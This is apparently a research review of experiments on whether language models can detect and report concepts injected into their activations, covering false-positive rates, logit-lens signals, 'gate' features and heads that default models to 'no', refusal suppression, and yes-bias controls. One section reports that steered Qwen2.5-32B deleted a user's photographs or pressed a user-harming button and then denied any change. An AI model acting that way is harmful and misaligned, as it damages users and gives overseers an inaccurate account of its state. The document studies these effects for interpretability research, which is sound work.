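The vision-language results in *Did I See It or Think It?* show how much the prompt can change the effect of the same intervention. Adding one direction produced a false alarm rate of 83% under the standard prompt. Under another prompt, labelled "INJECTED-first", the same direction produced one false alarm on 12 neutral images, while the model reported injections in 80% of trials. Twelve images are too few to establish a low rate, since the true rate could still be around a third (own arithmetic), but that would be far below 83%.

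### Measuring the rate for the case at hand

Experimenters should measure false positives separately for every model, prompt and dialogue format. A rate measured on Gemma3-27B applies only to that version of Gemma under that prompt, and a new adapter, a friendlier explanation or a fictional frame is enough to invalidate it. The control trials should therefore match the injection trials in everything except the injection, including the system prompt, chat formatting and trial numbers. If an experiment uses several wordings, each needs its own false-positive rate, because pooling them can hide a wording that produces many false positives.

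Repeated trials also need to be able to produce different results. Macar and colleagues, like Lindsey, sampled their systematic trials at temperature 1, where the model chooses each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so a hundred repeats of one control prompt will give essentially the same answer and count as a single trial. Ferrara used temperature 0 in his first study, but he varied the tasks.

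Even a false positive rate of zero has to be read alongside the detection rate. In all 17,640 of its reports in Ferrara's emotion study, the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed, whether or not there had been an injection.

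## Judging a denial

A model's denial is weak evidence that nobody injected anything. The chat version of Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at one of its main settings and made no false reports. If half of the trials contain an injection, the chance of one is 50% before the model answers and still 47% after it says "no" (own arithmetic). With b, H and F as in the formula for a "yes", the calculation is

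P(injection | "no") = b × (1 − H) / (b × (1 − H) + (1 − b) × (1 − F))

A false "no" can arise in three ways. The injection may have been too weak to leave a trace. It may have left a trace that never reaches the answer. Or the trace may affect some other output, such as the model's stated confidence or its choices, but not the answer. The answer is "no" in all three cases, so telling them apart requires further measurements.

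| Explanation for the "no" | What to measure | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The injection was too weak | Activations in injection and control trials, at several strengths | A classifier can't tell the two kinds of trial apart |
| The information doesn't reach the answer | Intermediate layers, and the position just before the answer | The trials differ there, but "yes" is hardly more likely in the output |
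| The information reaches another channel | The probability of "yes", stated confidence, behaviour | One of these changes while the answer stays at "no" |

### Was the injection strong enough?

The easiest check is whether the injection changed what the model wrote. Ferrara made this check in his study of injected pain, sadness and fear. At his two lower doses, adding a vector only while Llama-3.1-8B read the task left 59% of its answers identical to those it gave without one. When he also added the vector at every token of the answer, only 17% stayed identical. He used the second procedure for his main results, where 79% to 100% of answers changed, depending on the model, vector and dose. The denials in those runs therefore weren't due to the vectors having no effect.

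An injection can also leave a trace in the activations without changing any words. To look for one, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

score = w · x + b

where x is a vector of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted to trials that the researcher has labelled as altered or unaltered. A positive score means "altered". The researcher then tests the probe on trials it was not fitted to.

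In his earlier study of eight open models, Ferrara used such probes to decide which denials he could interpret. If a probe could not detect his intervention at a site, he would not count the model's denial there as a failure to report. He fitted each probe on 144 activation vectors and tested it on 48. Accuracy was 95.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Because luck could affect the score on such a small test set, he also refitted each probe 200 times with shuffled labels. No shuffled probe did as well as the real one, and 95% of them scored 62.5% or less.

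He ran these probes on only two of the eight models. The other six may have failed to report the intervention because it was too weak to leave a readable trace.

### A signal that fades in the last layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that information can be present in a model without reaching its answer. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, injecting a concept vector while the model processed an opening message and a short scripted reply, then removing the vector before asking about it.

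As a model processes text, each attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up earlier ones. The injection altered these stored vectors for the opening turn. That turn's wording was the same with or without an injection, and nothing was steering the model when the question came, so the concept could affect the answer only through the stored vectors. The answer therefore can't be explained by the model noticing its own odd output, or by the vector pushing the answer directly as the model wrote it. Both explanations are hard to rule out in Lindsey's design, where the vector stays on throughout the reply.

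The researchers began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes". Under a prompt close to Lindsey's, that probability averaged 0.2% in control trials and 0.3% after an injection. Someone who sampled answers instead would see almost only denials in both conditions, and would need about 39,000 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (own arithmetic).

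The researchers found a very different result inside the model when they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. They had injected the concept at layers 21 to 42 of 64, but injection and control trials began to differ only at about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Macar and colleagues traced default denial in Gemma3-27B to a particular circuit, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether the same circuit weakens the signal in Qwen.

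*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. For this analysis, Lederman and Mahowald kept only the trials in which a model gave a coherent denial, and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control trials, but it fell again in the late layers.

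A thousandfold increase in the ratio of "yes" to "no" can still leave "yes" very unlikely. If "yes" is 100,000 times less likely than "no" in a control trial, it would still be 100 times less likely after the increase. The result does show that injections the models denied still affected them internally. The vector stayed on during the answer here, so it could in principle have pushed the models towards "yes" whatever the question. Lederman and Mahowald checked this with simple questions whose answer is plainly no, and the injection substantially lowered the ratio on those questions.

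### Changing the prompt

If the last layers suppress a signal, a different prompt might let more of it reach the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document to the prompt explaining how a model's earlier states can influence its later processing through the stored keys and values, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The average probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% (39.2% in an earlier version of their paper), while in control trials it rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

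The 39.9% is an average probability over nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector. It is not a count of sampled answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the detection rates from other experiments. For example, if "yes" had a probability of 40% on every trial, a researcher who always took the most likely token would record only denials.

The results for the other prompts don't support the conclusion that the model needed an accurate explanation of where to look. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one. Chance is 50%.

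| Model | What the prompt says about the intervention | Added document | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Accurate: concepts added to activations | None | 50% |
| Qwen 32B | Accurate | On introspection | 70% |
| Qwen 32B | False: weights changed by finetuning | On introspection | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | Vague: a concept made "more salient" | None | 68% |
| Qwen 32B | Vague | Meaningless Latin filler | 84% |
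| Qwen 72B | Accurate | None | 55% |
| Qwen 72B | Accurate | On introspection | 89% |
| Llama 70B | Accurate | None | 75% |
| Llama 70B | Accurate | On introspection | 38% |

With the introspection document in place, the smaller Qwen model did better when the prompt gave a wrong description of the intervention than when it gave a correct one. It did just as well with a vague question and filler text. The vague question asks only whether some concept "seems particularly salient". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer this correctly because the concept is active, without registering that anyone had put it there.

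In Llama, the same document raised false positives to 97%. An injection made a "yes" less likely, lowering its probability to about 73% (calculated here from the balanced accuracy). A poetic text about attention had a similar effect on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen under the accurate description. It raised the rate of "yes" answers without an injection to 47%, and an injection lowered that rate.

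A denial therefore only shows how a model responds to one prompt, and it is worth trying others before concluding that the model can't detect an injection. But each new prompt needs its own control trials. Without them, a researcher who tried the introspection document on Llama would have seen denials turn into frequent "yes" answers and might have mistaken this for better detection.

### Eight models that could not report an intervention

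Ferrara's study of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, provides contrary evidence. He zeroed, scaled or otherwise altered activations, and the models' answers gave an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

A null result often means only that the sample was too small, so Ferrara used an equivalence test to find how large an effect the data could rule out. The test put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, but this bound comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison across all eight models used 508 pairs and found a d' of zero, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04. The equivalence test accounts for sampling error but not for the effect of unreadable replies.

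He then checked whether he had picked the wrong place to intervene. On three of the models, he altered attention heads and individual learned features as well as the residual stream, at layers ranging from 8 to 31. Over 1,113 pairs, the AUROC was 0.5036, which he again treats as chance. In about four out of five altered trials, the models declined to name a layer when asked which one had changed.

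The probes were more accurate at deeper layers. Ferrara altered layer 16, and when he read layers 20 and 24 instead, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B made no errors on the 48 test vectors. With a sample that small, I calculate that the true error rate could still be about 6%. Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report.

The probe results don't fully establish that. He averaged the activations over all positions in the prompt, including the ones he had altered, but the model begins its answer from the last position. A probe could therefore succeed even if little of the information had reached that position.

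### Injected pain states

His later study of pain closes this gap. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara used it as his pain vector. He applied each vector while a model read its task and wrote its answer, and asked it about changes only in a new turn.

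The injected state also changes the words of the answer, which the model can read back. Ferrara therefore asked for each report twice, once with the vector re-applied as the model processed the transcript and once with the same transcript but without any vector. Only a difference between the two reports can count as information from the internal state.

He found almost no sign that the models detected injected pain. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter against denying feelings, each under three wordings and four doses. In 35 of these 36 combinations, no report named pain when he had injected it. In the remaining one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B, with and without an adapter, named it in none of 2,880 trials. The one clear sign of detection came from Llama at the highest dose. In 8 of 120 trials,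 it reported some change, which it did not call pain, while the text-only version reported none.

This time the probe read the last token before the report, where the answer begins. It separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available. So the information was present at that token, and most of it did not come from the wording of the answer.

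One objection is that the vector was off while the model wrote its report, but Ferrara repeated the test with it on throughout. At about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but the same steered Llama also found pain in 38.3% of trials when Ferrara had it judge the tone of a neutral passage presented as someone else's. The vector was affecting whatever Llama wrote about emotion, not just its reports about itself. At that dose, Qwen2.5-32B did name other injected states more often in its own reports than when it judged the neutral passage: sadness in 44% compared with 28%, and fear in 16% compared with none.

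### Confidence, probabilities and actions

A model's confidence can partly reveal an intervention that its answers do not. In Ferrara's first study, the Qwen2.5-7B that always answered "no" was less confident after an intervention, and its confidence separated trials with an intervention from those without one with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). Unlike the yes-or-no result, this estimate barely changes when unreadable replies are counted. However, it was the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. In a second model, GLM-4-9B, the AUROC was only 0.571.

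A model may deny an injection with lower confidence because the intervention damaged its activations and made it less sure of any answer, rather than because it partly detected the injection. Asking for its confidence in an unrelated fact under the same intervention would help distinguish these explanations.

An injection can also leave a trace in the probabilities of answers that the model doesn't choose. In the pain study, Ferrara gave the smaller models a list of eleven possible states and measured how much re-applying the vector raised the probability of each. After he injected calm into Qwen2.5-7B at the highest dose, the probability of "calm" rose most in 55% of tasks, compared with the 9% expected by chance. Joy and the ocean left similar traces in Qwen, but pain and sadness never did. Nothing in Llama met his criteria.

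Injected vectors changed Qwen2.5-32B's actions far more than its reports. Ferrara offered the model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. Without an injection, it never deleted the photographs. It deleted them in 80% of trials under the pain vector, 29% under the sadness vector and 23% under a random vector. In 373 trials of a related task, the pain vector led the model to press a button that harmed the user. When asked afterwards what had changed, it never mentioned pain or any other change.

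These choices are crude evidence. In the related task, the model deleted the user's files in 67% of trials when the prompt described that button first and in 9% when it came second, so much of the effect was a shift towards the first option. A vector can also push a model towards destructive choices without the model representing that it is in pain. The experiment does show that a model's denial doesn't guarantee that an injection has left its behaviour unchanged.

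Sometimes the injected content is recognisable in the text a model writes. When an unsteered copy of a model read the answers written under the strongest pain vector, it recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the model. The models that had written those answers almost never named pain when they reread them without the vector.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Ferrara always took the model's most likely answer, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the probability of "yes" even when "no" was far ahead. Treating their average probabilities as rates, the plain prompt gives an AUROC of

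0.5 + (0.003 − 0.002) / 2 = 0.5005

which is practically Ferrara's 0.5007. With the introspection document it becomes about 0.70 (own arithmetic). On a plain prompt, then, the two studies agree that the answers are nearly useless. The striking result needed a prompt of a kind that Ferrara did not try.

Model size is another possible explanation, since his first study stopped at 15 billion parameters and the signals in intermediate layers come from models with 32 billion or more. But it can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-32B is closely related to the model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, yet without an adapter it denied any change throughout the main runs of the pain study, in which the vector was off during the question.

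The kind of intervention probably matters more. Zeroing or scaling activations at one layer doesn't add a concept, and a model may not have learned to connect such damage with the word "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added meaningful vectors across 22 layers and found that the model could also partly identify the concept. When they replaced these vectors with random noise of the same size, the probability of "yes" hardly changed, which fits Ferrara's null result. But pain and sadness are also meaningful concepts, so this doesn't explain the denials in the main runs of his second study.

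Ferrara ran his probability and layer-by-layer tests only on the smaller models, so the larger Qwen2.5-32B could have a signal like the one in its relative despite its denials. One could test this by injecting the pain vector into Qwen2.5-32B, giving it the introspection document, and measuring the probability of "yes" at each layer.

### Readable by a probe, unused by the model

The probe results don't justify concluding that the models know about the injection and won't admit it. A probe is trained on labels that only the researcher has, and it can use any difference between the two sets of activations, including one that the model's later layers ignore. The injection itself guarantees that some difference exists.

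Ferrara tested more directly whether a readable state is enough. He took transcripts with no injection and added the pain direction only at the position where the report begins, where an answer could have used it, at seven depths and two strengths. Pain was the top answer in at most 5 of 60 trials for Llama and 1 of 60 for Qwen2.5-7B, no better than picking from the eleven options at random. He cautions that a vector at one token may not reproduce the state that builds up when a whole passage is steered.

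The logit lens gives somewhat better evidence than a probe because it involves no training on labelled trials and uses the matrix with which the model itself produces words. A rise in "yes" is therefore already in a form that could become an answer. But the last layers are part of how the model arrives at its answer, so a rise at layer 60 doesn't show that the model had already reached "yes" and then suppressed it. The rise may also reflect something other than a representation of the injection.

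Ferrara and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used trained or existing instruments to detect the signal, but apart from Ferrara's single-token test, they did not change it. To show that a model uses the signal, a researcher would have to measure how activations just before the answer differ between injection and control trials, add that difference to a control trial, and see whether "yes" becomes more likely. Removing the difference from an injection trial should make "yes" less likely. Ferrara says this transplant experiment is still needed. He did train adapters that let the models name the injected states on every held-out task, but he points out that the training may have created a route from state to words that was not there before.

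## Why "no" is the default answer

Gemma3-27B has a group of components that push the model towards "no" by default and weaken when something disturbs the activations. Macar and colleagues copied these components' values between trials. Copying values from injection trials into control trials made the model report injections that hadn't happened, while copying control values into injection trials made it deny injections it would otherwise have reported.

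### Concepts that Gemma never reports

Most of these experiments add the vector at layer 37 of 62, at strength 4. At that setting, Gemma reported 38.2% of injections, averaged over 500 concepts with 100 trials each. (The 10.8% detection rate comes from strength 2.) The rate varied widely between concepts. Gemma reported 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 in none. Garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions were easy for it to detect, while irony, karma, silk and mirrors were among the concepts it never reported.

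When the silk vector was injected, the model's denial read like an ordinary control answer. The model also denied detecting anything when the mirrors vector was injected, but then said it had been considering "the inherent limitations of self-perception", so that vector had probably influenced the text.

The size of the vector explains very little of this. Its correlation with the detection rate was −0.15, so Gemma reported larger vectors slightly less often. Explaining the denials requires looking at what the later layers do with a vector.

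### From a layer to its features

Besides its attention part, each layer of the model has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately.

Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time, in the layers after the injection, with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injection trial into a control trial. Replacing a layer's attention output made little difference. In the base model, no single component had a meaningful effect in either direction.

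The output of an MLP is a list of 5,376 numbers, and a single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as text about geology. One tool for finding them is a transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. In simplified form, it computes

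activation of a feature = max(0, r · x + b)

MLP output ≈ sum of (activation × w) over all features

where x is the input to the MLP, r is the direction that the feature reads, w is the direction that it writes, and b is a fixed offset. Google has published transcoders for Gemma 3 under the name Gemma Scope 2, and the version used here has about 262,000 features per layer.

To test a feature, the researchers changed the MLP's output as if the feature had a different activation:

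new output = old output + (target activation − current activation) × w

On injection trials, the researchers set the feature to the value it has without an injection, which removes its response to the injection. On control trials, they set it to its value from an injection trial. They made both changes at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

### Gates and evidence carriers

To find what produces the "no", Macar and colleagues scored every feature by how far it pushes the next token towards "yes" or "no":

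score = activation × w · (u(yes) − u(no))

Here u(yes) and u(no) are the directions that the model's final matrix uses to score the two words. A feature with a negative score promotes "no". The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidates for what they call gate features.

The highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active in ordinary text just before an emphatic or definite "no", such as a shop's answer to whether wheel covers will scratch the wheels. Another gate, in layer 50, is active before the "no" in phrases such as "look no further" and "to no avail". So the gates seem to be part of how the model produces the word "no" in general, not just in response to questions about inner states.

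Many gates are most active when there is no injection. Their activation falls whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it, so a plot of activation against injection strength forms an inverted V with its peak near zero.

A single feature could not easily produce this shape from the injected vector alone. If s is the strength and v is the concept vector, the feature reads

r · (h + s × v) = r · h + s × (r · v)

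which is a straight line in s. If the line falls as s increases, it rises as s decreases. For the gate to fall both ways, other features have to respond first, some to one direction and some to the other. A simplified gate with two such features would be

gate = max(0, g − a × max(0, s) − c × max(0, −s))

where g is its activation without an injection, and a and c are positive numbers that give the strength of each feature's suppression. The expression equals g when s is zero and falls on both sides.

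Macar and colleagues call these earlier features evidence carriers. They searched for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger, correlate with detection and identification, and write in a direction that lowers the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, concentrated in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts related to what the feature represents. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to the granite vector, and one for astronomy responds to constellations. Others respond to several unrelated concepts. A feature for interjections and informal phrases, for instance, is active for bread, trees and monuments.

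In rough outline, injecting the bread vector activates features for food along with more general ones. These activate evidence carriers in the next few layers, which together lower the gates from layer 45 onwards. This weakens the push towards "no", so the model can answer "yes". If the carriers don't lower the gates enough, the answer stays "no".

To check the link between carriers and gates, the researchers removed the carriers' response to the injection and measured the top gate. Its activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Removing the features with the weakest links to the gate left its activation almost unchanged. The pattern held for both trees, which Gemma reported in 97% of trials, and monuments, which it never reported. Two other gates gave similar results.

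The top gate tends to stay more active for concepts that Gemma denies detecting, but the correlation between its activation and detection is only −0.228. The gate therefore explains about 5% of the variation in detection (my calculation, from squaring the correlation), so it alone would be a poor guide to whether the model will deny a given injection.

### What happens when researchers change the gates

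The main causal tests used 100 randomly chosen concepts with ten trials each.

| Features changed | Detection in injection trials after removing their response | Reports in control trials after copying in their response |
|---|---|---|
| Top gates, up to 200 | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| 200 features that most promote "yes" | Little change | Near zero |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |

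Setting the gates back to their control values removed about three quarters of the reports, even though the vector was still present. When the researchers began the answer with a claim of detection, the model still identified the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before they changed the gates. The model therefore still had usable information about the concept in many of the trials where it now denied detecting anything.

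The control trials show the opposite error, false positives. With no concept injected, lowering the gates to the values they take under an injection made the model report one in up to a quarter of trials. This suggests that anything else that lowers the gates could also produce a false report. "Trial 30" might work this way, but that is a guess. Measuring the gates under that prompt would be an easy way to test it.

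The gate result is partly circular. The researchers picked the gates because they promote "no", so making them more active was bound to favour "no" to some degree. The "yes" features are a useful comparison because the researchers picked them using the same score with the opposite sign. If a large score were enough, changing those features should have affected detection too, but it didn't. In Gemma, an injection seems to produce a "yes" mostly by weakening "no".

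The carriers work less directly than the gates. Hundreds of thousands of carriers are needed to match the effect of fewer than 200 gates, and copying all of them into control trials produces fewer than half as many false reports. No small set of carriers reliably indicates that an injection has taken place.

### The inverted V in the base model

The base version of Gemma shows a much weaker inverted V, which fits the finding that models learn to tell injection trials from controls only during preference training. Macar and colleagues conclude that later training builds the gating mechanism.

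The comparison used a transcoder trained on the chat model to read the base model's features, and a poor fit could have flattened the curve. But the experiment that replaced whole MLP outputs did not use a transcoder, and it also found no special role for layer 45 in the base model.

The model's rescaling may also contribute to the shape. Before each MLP, the model scales the residual stream to a standard size, so a large added vector shrinks everything else in it, including whatever activates the gate. Rescaling can't be the full explanation, since the base model does it too.

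### Refusal is a separate source of denials

Chat training also teaches models to refuse some requests and, often, to deny having thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit kept models from reporting injections they had detected. When they suppressed Gemma's refusal behaviour, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A random change of the same size mostly gave no improvement. At the best setting for each model, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate improved by 58.2 points for Gemma but only 14.6 for OLMo-3.1-32B.

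Suppressing refusal may only have made the model more willing to say "yes", which could produce these rates without any improvement in introspection. The refusal-suppressed version has a d' of about 1.8. A model with the same d' that detected only 10.8% of injections would have a false-positive rate of about 0.12%, or one false report in 850 control trials (own arithmetic), so 300 control trials would probably produce none. The ordinary chat version may therefore distinguish injection trials from control trials just as well, but with a much stricter threshold for reporting.

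A "no" from the refusal-suppressed version is better evidence that nothing was injected. If half of the trials contain an injection, the chance of one after a "no" is 28%, compared with 47% for the ordinary version (own arithmetic). The refusal-suppressed version also makes more false reports, but preference training on answers that affirm internal states raised Gemma's detection rate with almost no increase in false reports, and so did a vector trained for the purpose.

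Several results suggest that the gates are not refusal features, even though refusal matters a great deal. When the researchers suppress refusal, the inverted V remains and layer 45 is still the most important layer. Suppression should have weakened both if the gates were part of the refusal mechanism. The texts that activate the gates also include plain factual answers unrelated to refusing a request, such as whether a photograph will have a watermark. The direction that best separates reported from denied concepts is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.09.

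At least two influences therefore appear to push Gemma toward denial, and weakening one leaves the other in place. It is unclear how refusal lowers detection. After the researchers suppressed refusal, some evidence carriers correlated less closely with detection, which may mean the model was using other routes from the injection to the answer.

### Gate heads in three smaller models

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a comparable mechanism with a different task. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They took the highest-scoring permitted answer at the first output token as its response, so a judge had no free text to grade and the model had no earlier output to read back.

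They studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each select which tokens to read from. In each model, they searched the middle layers for the 32 heads whose outputs, when swapped between trials, most changed whether the model reported a position, and called these gate heads. They selected one set for producing reports and another for suppressing them, and about half of the heads appeared in both. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

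| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" in injection trials | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with gate heads set to control values | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| A position named in control trials | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, with gate heads set to injection values | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

As in the larger Gemma, changing a small group of components, here attention heads, makes the model both deny real injections and report injections that never happened. Zou and colleagues chose these heads because they had this effect, but measured it on concepts and words not used in the search. On validation data, random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers had weaker effects.

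One or two heads in a later layer, which the researchers call router heads, help select the position. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When they set the gate heads to control values but kept the router heads' outputs from an injection, the models answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials. A model can therefore contain information about where an injection is and still answer "none".

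According to both studies, whether a model reports an injection depends largely on different components from those that supply the details, and the injection's size is a poor guide to whether the model will report it. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. For the well-located concepts, the changes that reached the gate heads were only 1.04 to 1.22 times as large, but the heads' alignment with those changes was 1.13 to 3.85 times as strong.

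Macar and colleagues found the gating in an MLP and found no single attention head that mattered, while Zou and colleagues found it in attention heads and did not study MLPs. Differences in method probably explain some of this disagreement, because testing heads or attention layers one at a time can miss a group of 32 heads spread over several layers. The tasks also differ. Naming one of ten positions requires the model to carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, which is what attention does. The two groups may also have found different mechanisms. Zou and colleagues injected at the start of their models, in layer 0 or 3, and did not show that their gate heads promote "none" until an injection suppresses them.

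Whether denial is the default depends on the wording. When the digit labels were shuffled, Llama-3.1-8B answered "none" in only 13% of control trials and named a position in the rest.

### How much the circuit explains

Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation. The objection applies more to the individual gates and carriers than to layer 45, because Macar and colleagues identified that layer by replacing the MLP's actual output.

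Even taken at face value, the features only partly explain detection. The activations of 4,500 of them predict 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for the concept vectors alone. Copying the gates' response into control trials also produced fewer reports than a real injection does, so something besides the gates must contribute to a "yes" answer.

Nearly all the feature-level evidence comes from one model, Gemma, partly because suitable transcoders were available for it. The account may not extend to small models, where *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the entire rise in "yes" under injection to a general shift towards agreement. Even in Gemma, the circuit tests all use the question about injected thoughts. The gates respond to "no" in text about wheel covers and watermarks, so an injection that lowers their activation might also make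 the model answer "yes" to questions unrelated to its internal state.

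## Judging a "yes": detection or a push towards agreement

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, and in the standard experiment this bias would look like perfect detection. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question, even one unrelated to injected thoughts, whenever someone adds a vector to its activations. Its detection rate is 100%. Control trials have no added vector and therefore no bias, so the model answers "no" and its false-positive rate is 0%. Both d' and AUROC would be at their maximum.

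More control trials don't help, because they have no injection and so can't show the bias it causes. The researcher has to leave the injection on and change the question. If the same vector, at the same layer and strength, also makes the model agree that most spiders have six legs, its "yes" to the question about injected thoughts is much weaker evidence that it detected the injection.

### Reports that bypass the state

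Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a general problem of which yes-bias is one case. To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, a researcher changes the state and looks for a change in the report:

intervention → state → report

But the intervention may also affect the report directly:

intervention → report

The report would then be accurate and would change whenever the researcher intervened, but it wouldn't depend on the state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. It can also occur outside concept injection. For example, some researchers finetune a model to take risks and then ask whether it is a risk-taker. The finetuning may have taught the model to take risks and, separately, to describe itself as a risk-taker.

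Naming the injected concept is very vulnerable to bypassing, because the vector itself makes the word more likely. Morris and Plunkett thought detection was safer. An all-caps vector relates to capital letters, not injections, and they saw no way for it to produce a report of an injection except through the altered state. They called Lindsey's experiment the only one they knew of that effectively ruled out bypassing.

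Morris and Plunkett's argument assumes that a vector has only the effects its label suggests. Yes-bias is one way that assumption can fail, and a commenter named Derek pointed out another. He imagined a playwright who bets that he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation. The easiest way is to have the patient report seeing an aardvark, so the patient's line has to begin with "yes". A model steered towards oceans might likewise claim to detect an injection because the claim is a natural way to bring up the ocean. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post conceding that detection might be open to bypassing after all.

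Lindsey tested whether the model claims detection just to have a way to bring up the injected concept. The changed prompt let a model that detected nothing talk about a concept of its choice, so Opus 4.1 could deny the injection and still mention the injected concept. Its success rate was 18% of 50 trials, close to the usual 20%. That is decent evidence against this explanation, but it rests on nine successes, and the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31% (own arithmetic). If the model had been equally likely to bring up the concept either way, the rate should have fallen to around 10%, which this small sample doesn't quite rule out. The test also doesn't rule out a simple bias towards answering "yes", since the new prompt still allows that answer.

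### Counting answers and measuring shifts

A model can move a long way towards "yes" without ever saying it. Researchers who suspect yes-bias therefore look at logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The usual measure is

L = logit("yes") − logit("no")

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). An L of zero means 50%, and an L of −4 means about 2%. The shift caused by an injection is L with the vector minus L without it. To remove yes-bias, the researcher subtracts the shift on a control question:

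net signal = shift(detection question) − shift(control question)

In the invented example below, the injection adds 5 to L on both questions, so the net signal is zero.

| | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | "Does 1 + 1 = 3?" |
|---|---|---|
| L without injection | −4 | −8 |
| Probability of "yes" | 2% | 0.03% |
| L with injection | +1 | −3 |
| Probability of "yes" | 73% | 5% |

The results for the two questions differ only because the model had different probabilities of answering "yes" to them before the injection. Counting answers alone would make it seem that the model reports most injections and remains reliable about arithmetic.

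### The same shift on every question

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found this pattern in Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, an open model with 22 billion parameters. Godet added the all-caps vector at the last token of the prompt and compared the question about injected thoughts with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Without the vector, the model always answered "no" to both. As the strength increased, L rose similarly on both questions, and it varied across layers in the same pattern. At a strength of about 6, the model said "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. A researcher who tested only that strength and counted answers would have mistaken this for introspection. Smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, showed the same effect.

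Godet attributes this to confusion. L averages about zero over text in general, so a disturbance unrelated to the question tends to move a confident "no" towards an even split between "yes" and "no".

One sum and mostly one vector are weak evidence for a general conclusion. When a commenter repeated the test on Gemma 2 models, with vectors made by Lindsey's recipe, the results depended on the concept. The "logic" vector changed the answer to the detection question to "yes", while L on the control question stayed below its starting value. The "water" vector changed both answers to "yes".

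Hahami, Sinha and colleagues ran a larger test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), first released in December 2025 as *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. They injected one of ten concepts at the tokens of a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. They also asked control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, and the net signal averaged −0.01 logits. The average matters more than the correlation, which would have been just as high if every detection shift had been twice the size of the control shift.

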